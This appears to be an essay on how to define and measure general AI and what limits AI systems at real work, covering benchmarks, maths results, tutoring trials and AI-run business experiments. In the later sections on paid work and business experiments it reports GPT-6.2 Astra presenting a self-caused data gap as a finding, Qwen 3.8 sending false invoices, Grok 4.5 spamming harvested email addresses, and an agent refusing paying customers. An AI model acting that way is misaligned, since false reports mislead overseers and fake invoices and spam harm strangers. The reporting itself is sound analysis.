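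These figures depend partly on how zero scores are handled. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of a full score to avoid multiplying by zero, which raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 16%. (Fourati used a slightly different set of scores, with an average of 58%.) Using one thousandth instead would roughly double the 16%, though neither replacement value is based on a measurement of the model.

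The geometric mean also depends on how finely the domains are divided. The hierarchy of human abilities traditionally treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 2 out of 10 for memory, and its geometric mean over the nine domains would have been 54%. Dividing the domains further can lower the result. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, one of the five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, so a geometric mean of those parts would also be zero.

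Fourati supports the 24% by noting that it is closer than the ordinary average to GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 scores of 10% to 18%. The match is probably a coincidence. GPT-5 scored low on Fourati's measure mainly because of long-term memory storage, which ARC-AGI-2 does not test, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since passed 90%.

### Weighting abilities by what depends on them

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that giving every ability equal weight ignores how abilities support one another. A slow system can still reason and learn, given time, but one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. Weakening fluid reasoning would also damage mathematics, reading comprehension and planning. Reynolds would therefore give more weight to abilities that many others depend on.

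Ideally, researchers would find these weights by weakening one ability at a time and measuring the effect on the others, which they could do in AI systems but not ethically in people. Until then, Reynolds suggests starting mainly from how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, adjusted for which abilities seem to depend on others. In Reynolds's illustrative example, reasoning gets 14%, general knowledge and mathematics 13% each, memory storage and retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%.

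With these weights, GPT-5 would score about 64%, more than it does with equal weights, because its worst domain counts for less. This is odd, since the argument began with the importance of memory. It probably happens because the weights are based on correlations between people's test scores. Almost everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories, so their scores provide little evidence about what would happen to someone who could not.

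Reynolds's weights favour abstract reasoning. Emotional intelligence is not among the domains, and the argument for the weights supports it less. Reasoning and knowledge help people understand emotions, but it is harder to name a cognitive skill that would fail without the ability to calm someone down. An ability can still be essential to a task even if no other ability depends on it. For example, a carer who cannot tell that a patient is frightened is seriously limited in the job, even if all their other abilities are strong.

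### Whether a machine needs the human profile

Hendrycks and colleagues modelled their definition on the human mind because it is the only existing example of general intelligence, but a machine might do what people do with a different mix of strengths. In September 2026, Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. In people, by contrast, language is a distinct faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics or play chess. Musser adds that today's models can use other software to make up for their weaknesses.

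Burnell and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think some aspects of human cognition are likely to be irrelevant to machines, and they judge a system by what it accomplishes, regardless of how. They also prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, rather than the model alone. They admit that this is awkward, because the same model then seems more intelligent when it has better software around it.

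Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such aids, which they call "capability contortions". Their main example is giving a model a very long text to read in place of a long-term memory. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that depend on days or weeks of accumulated experience. Over shorter periods such aids can work well, as Astra's results with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses showed. To test longer periods, Reynolds proposes teaching a system something, ending the session, and checking later whether the system has retained it. If a system with a file of notes passed that test as reliably as a person does from memory, it would be hard to explain why its lack of a human-like memory mattered.

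The case for a different profile is strongest for abstract reasoning, because anyone can check whether an answer is right. A system that finds a rule by testing thousands of short programs has still found the rule. The remaining objection concerns efficiency. Joscha Bach, a researcher Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet.

The value of emotional support depends partly on who gives it. In experiments by Rubin and colleagues, people found the same reply less supportive when they believed a machine had written it. A machine could therefore choose its words as well as any counsellor and still help less. Under an economic definition of general AI, this would count against the machine, because it would do that part of the work less well. It would not affect the machine's score from Hendrycks and colleagues, who measure ability, not economic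 value.

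## What limits AI systems in real work

A system can do well under most of these definitions and still be of little use to an employer. If a missing ability is a bottleneck, systems should keep failing at the part of the job that needs it, however much they improve elsewhere. How much this limits them also depends on how large that part is.

### The arithmetic of an unfinished job

Suppose that a consultant spends ten hours on a report, eight of them analysing data and two talking to the client's anxious staff. If a machine did all the analysis in an instant, the report would still take two hours, so the work would go five times as fast and no faster. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the same point in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a machine can do a share $p$ of a job, and does that share $k$ times as fast as a person, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

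$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

| Machine's speed on its share ($k$) | Speed-up if it does 80% of the job | Speed-up if it does 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times a person's | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 10 |

Once the machine is ten times as fast as a person, raising its share from 80% to 90% gains more than unlimited speed would.

The formula can overstate the speed-up because it leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. If the consultant needs an hour to check the analysis, the report takes three hours and the speed-up is only 3.3. The formula can also make the limit look stricter than it is. A firm that saves eight hours on every report can hire more people to talk to clients, so its total output may grow more than fivefold, even though the extra hiring doesn't make any single report arrive sooner.

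The formula also doesn't show which ability is missing. Anyone who calls emotional intelligence or abstract reasoning the bottleneck has to show that the last fifth of the job remains undone because AI lacks that ability.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Recent results in research mathematics, which relies heavily on abstract reasoning, suggest that weak abstract reasoning is not the main limit on AI. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results for 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore made headway on about 9% of them. About 45% of the papers included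 proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes this kind of checking.

One result from that autumn concerns multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ grids of numbers, which computers do constantly. The school method takes about $n^3$ steps. Researchers had spent decades cutting the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2 eventually. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes how OpenAI first published a method that takes about $n^{2.25}$ steps, then an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. With this method, doubling $n$ for very large grids multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. A model could hardly have copied this answer from its training data, since many experts expected a different one.

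A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out, was announced in November. Faisal credits the proof to Levent Alpöge working with Claude. On 21 November, Mowshowitz mentioned in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that a proof had been announced in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

These results rule out the claim that AI in general lacks abstract reasoning. They are weaker evidence of what AI can do at work, because mathematics suits machines unusually well. Its problems are stated exactly, a program can often check the answers, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Solving 9% of a list of open problems is a major success when a reliable checker can reject the wrong answers, but a pharmacist who was right that rarely would endanger patients. Faisal also reports the ARC Prize team's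 view that AI can now work through open problems exhaustively once somebody has formalised them. It remains unclear who would formalise the problems and decide which are worth solving.

### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

Researchers call the ability to make such decisions "taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Its benchmark tests the last two.

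The test has eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test proposes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so the first model gains no advantage from being better at programming. The first model then chooses the next experiment. This continues until it has used 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same budgets and the same model to write and run their code, with at least two experts on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

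They then compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{processor hours the expert needed}}{\text{processor hours the model needed}}$$

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus was probably better than the best expert attempts, but by an uncertain amount. The leading models have improved faster in speed than in the quality of their final results. Since December 2025 their multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of their results, relative to the experts', has doubled only about every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration.

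The results from TASTE, a benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, are much less favorable. According to Anthropic, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 generate proposals for AI safety research and recruited experienced safety researchers to rate them. Models are shown 92 pairs of these proposals and must pick the one the experts preferred in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

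The decline from August to November probably means little. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so Fable 5's result was itself barely distinguishable from luck. The gap between every tested model and the human 77% is harder to dismiss, but the answer key consists of opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have taught us more, and the researchers' first ratings predicted their colleagues' preferences little better than chance. Agreement improved after the raters discussed their scores and the team kept only the ones they were confident about.

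The two benchmarks also differ in whether a model can learn from its mistakes. In TasteVal, testing a poor first guess takes an hour or two and produces a number the model can use to improve its next guess. Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback. In TASTE, the model gets one look and no feedback. TasteVal is closer to the situation of a laboratory that can run a hundred small experiments, and TASTE to that of a funder choosing between two five-year projects.

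*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares AI models' research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to come up with better questions. This fits the contrast between TasteVal and TASTE, although one scholar's publications are a narrow and demanding standard.

### The invention gap

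ARC Prize has begun work on a test of something similar. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to measure what it calls the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. Case and Danger describe the test's subject as open-ended innovation.

In the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the solver must find a rule. In ARC-AGI-3 games, the player must also find the goal, which the designers have already set. Inventing a game that people will still want to play in a hundred years is a different kind of task, because there is no existing rule or goal to find. It is also much harder to score. An answer key cannot contain an idea that nobody has had, so ARC Prize will need another way to tell a good invention from a merely unusual one.

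It is debatable whether current models lack the ability to invent. A proof that settles a famous problem must contain steps nobody had written down before, and in that sense models already invent, but people set the goal. Riemann did something different in 1859. He saw that the behaviour of a particular function would reveal the pattern of the primes, and he made a guess about that function that occupied mathematicians for more than 160 years. No published test shows a model doing anything comparable, though very few people have done so either.

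If AI lacks the ability to decide what deserves attention, "abstract reasoning" is a poor name for the gap, since the strongest models are already very good at finding and applying rules. That ability depends partly on skill with rules, but also on knowing what other people need and what has already bored them.

### Persuasion and teaching

Persuading a stranger to give money seems to depend mainly on emotional intelligence. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Judged by results alone, AI already outperforms professionals in at least one job that depends on handling people.

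Emotional skill may not be the reason. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded people largely by packing their replies with factual claims. A chatbot that never runs out of arguments could be more persuasive than a canvasser who is much better at reading people. Persuasion also depends on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot slip arguments about an economic policy into its conversations whenever the subject arose. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point after eight weeks, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

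Teaching is a better test of patience and encouragement, because a pupil has to keep working for weeks. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

| Trial | Use of the AI tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Sierra Leone | Eight weeks, led by teachers | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, 18 schools in Tennessee | Added to Khan Academy's lessons; pupils rarely used it | Small gains, like those from the lessons without it |
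| Liu and colleagues, one US university, 30 instructors | Available to students in some sections of a course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

If scores follow a bell curve, the gain in Sierra Leone would lift an average pupil to about the 60th percentile, and the loss at the American university would drop an average student to about the 36th. AI tutoring helped most where a teacher ran the sessions. Perhaps the software could explain mathematics but not motivate students to learn it, and the teachers provided that motivation. If so, a lack of emotional skill limited the software. But the trials differed in country, age, subject and software, and the students whose grades fell may have let the tutor do their thinking. A trial that varied only the teacher's role would be stronger evidence than these three together.

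### How much work depends on social skill

Economists saw social skill as a barrier to automation long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne examined 702 American occupations and named three engineering bottlenecks: social intelligence, creative intelligence, and the ability to perceive and handle objects. They judged a job's need for social intelligence from official ratings of how much it involves noticing people's reactions, negotiating, persuading and caring for others. They estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk from automation and 33% at low risk. One or more of the bottlenecks protected most of the low-risk work, though the need for persuasion no longer seems to offer much protection.

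Harvard economist David Deming found in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012. Jobs heavy in mathematics but light in social contact shrank by 3.3 points. Deming's explanation is that people who get on well with others can more easily divide up work so that each does what they do best. Some of that advantage comes from working with other people, so it might shrink if more colleagues were machines.

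Neither study gives the number required for the speed-up formula, because both classify whole jobs rather than hours of work. A nurse's job counts as social, including the hours spent on records. If dealing with people took a quarter of all working time and machines could do none of it, the economy's work as a whole could get at most four times faster, however much the rest sped up. But machines can already do some of the work that involves dealing with people.

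Another part may stay with people even if machines become good at it. Wenger and colleagues' participants rated AI replies as more empathic but still chose the human ones more often than not. Audiences also pay to watch people play chess, even though phone software plays better. The formula treats tasks that clients want a person to do the same as tasks that a machine cannot do. Further training might enable machines to do the second kind, but clients will keep preferring a person for the first unless their attitudes change.

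Hiding who did the work can help distinguish a lack of skill from a preference for human workers. If clients are as satisfied with the machine's work as with a person's until they learn where it came from, the machine had the skill and the obstacle is the preference. The label experiments on emotional support found some of each effect. The test is hardly possible for work such as nursing or hospice care, which nobody can deliver anonymously.

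### Benchmarks of paid work

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. In its first results, from October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. According to a reader's comment under Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), 45.6% of the failures involved work below professional quality, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. Those agents are now more than a year old, so the 2.5% is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

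The article itself describes a more recent test by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results as it would mark an employee's. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues point out that an employee who handed in such work would have to do it again.

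Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, but its chart was cluttered, while the human designer's was simple.

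The chart could count as a failure of abstract reasoning, since the model had to infer a rule from examples, or equally as a failure to imagine the reader, which is closer to theory of mind. Astra made a different kind of mistake. It did not consider that an output limit in its own set-up might have cut off the answer, though a model that can prove theorems surely has the knowledge to recognize that possibility.

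Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees when it repeated the exercise with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. However, Epoch had dropped a chart-making task from the first test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A benchmark that removes each task as soon as a model masters it will always show models failing, even as the staff have less to do.

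In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report still lower scores. Their benchmark covers fields in which they think AI will be most valuable, including chip design, finance, law and materials science. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark was released in early November. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues give the number of tasks as 206 and rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they find it weak at software engineering. The tasks are meant to be at the limit of what models can do, so a score of 12% does not mean that models can do 12% of the work in these professions. Work such as chip design requires little emotional intelligence, so a lack of it is unlikely to explain the low scores in such fields.

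### Fifteen real businesses

Running a business combines nearly everything in these tests, and it also involves customers who can leave. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, three models started five businesses each. Faisal (2026) describes the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, web hosting, email and a browser. The models had to think of a product that customers could not get by simply asking a chatbot, and deliver it within 24 hours. They could not send unsolicited messages.

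| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $311 |

All 15 AI-run businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. Astra ranked first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising, requested human help 21 times, and applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

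Fable lost money selling energy-code reports to builders, same-day funeral programmes, and other products. Its revenue and losses imply that it spent about $1,711, or $155 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue, nearly enough to cover its costs if the extra orders cost nothing to fill.

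It is unclear why so few visitors bought anything. The prices may have been wrong, the products unwanted or the websites unconvincing, and the shops were too new to have reviews. No human founders worked under the same rules for comparison, and few would have made a profit in 77 hours. With only five businesses per model, one popular product could also have changed the models' ranking. The evidence supports little beyond Andon Labs' own conclusion that models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

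Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with looser rules, in which seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job-seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Most of the models chose to stay idle more than half the time, one of them for over 40 hours in a row.

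Any of these models could explain why people resent a bill for work they never ordered. The invoices look like a larger-scale version of the failure in *SimpleToM*, where a model can identify what a person thinks but does not act on it. The invoices are also dishonest, and an instruction that mentions only money encourages that. If this counts as weak emotional intelligence, the weakness is in how the models act, so tests of whether they can explain emotions would miss it.

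### Memory and reliability

Andon Labs had also put a Gemini agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, which opened in April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona arranged the electricity, the hiring advertisements and a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, tinned tomatoes that no dish required, and bread in the wrong amounts or too late. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona forgot past orders once they dropped out of the text the model could see.

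This is the weakness for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero. Keeping more of a model's earlier reasoning and messages also had a large effect in OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 test. A stock list would solve the rubber gloves problem, but learning a job takes more than remembering facts. Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* compares working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and leaving written instructions for the next. No pupil would learn to play this way, however good the instructions. Patel considered this inability to improve through practice the main obstacle to replacing office workers.

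The argument is persuasive for skills that are hard to describe, but weaker for work that people do mostly in writing, where a good file of notes may work nearly as well. Models can follow a plan for a long time in a simple setting. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. The real businesses lasted barely three days and lost money, so poor memory over long periods cannot be the whole explanation.

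Small errors also add up over a long job, as in the Tower of Hanoi. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 200-step task without a mistake in only about 13% of attempts. Errors matter much less if the agent notices them, which is why AI has advanced much further in mathematics and programming, where checks are automatic, than in other work. Astra's faulty pilot experiment had no such check, and its report presented the result of one wrong setting as a finding.

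### Physical work and computing power

Mona could hire baristas but could not make coffee. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" general AI, but limits the term to intellectual tasks done on a computer. That excludes dealing with people and the physical world and, as Mollick says, most actual jobs. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that 37% of American jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, can be done entirely from home. A system that did all of those jobs and no others would do less than half of paid work by value. These figures somewhat overstate the physical limit, because some of the other jobs require presence more for company than for manual skill, and many include desk work. Even so, the physical limit probably holds AI back more than a lack of either emotional intelligence or abstract reasoning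 does.

The cost of computing limits work that a model could otherwise do. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used about $2,800 of computing, or $400 each, more than the $300 each had to invest. Kan and colleagues remark that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. By contrast, Opus 5.5 cost a small fraction of what Jaffe and Sherburn's experts did. These cases differ because experts in machine learning are expensive and small shops earn very little.

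Computing power also limits the speed of research, since experiments take time to run. Suppose experiments take 60% of a project's time and thinking takes 40%. A model that thought instantly would make the project about 1.7 times as fast. If it also chose experiments as well as Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal, and so needed 2.3 times less computing, the project would go about 3.8 times as fast.
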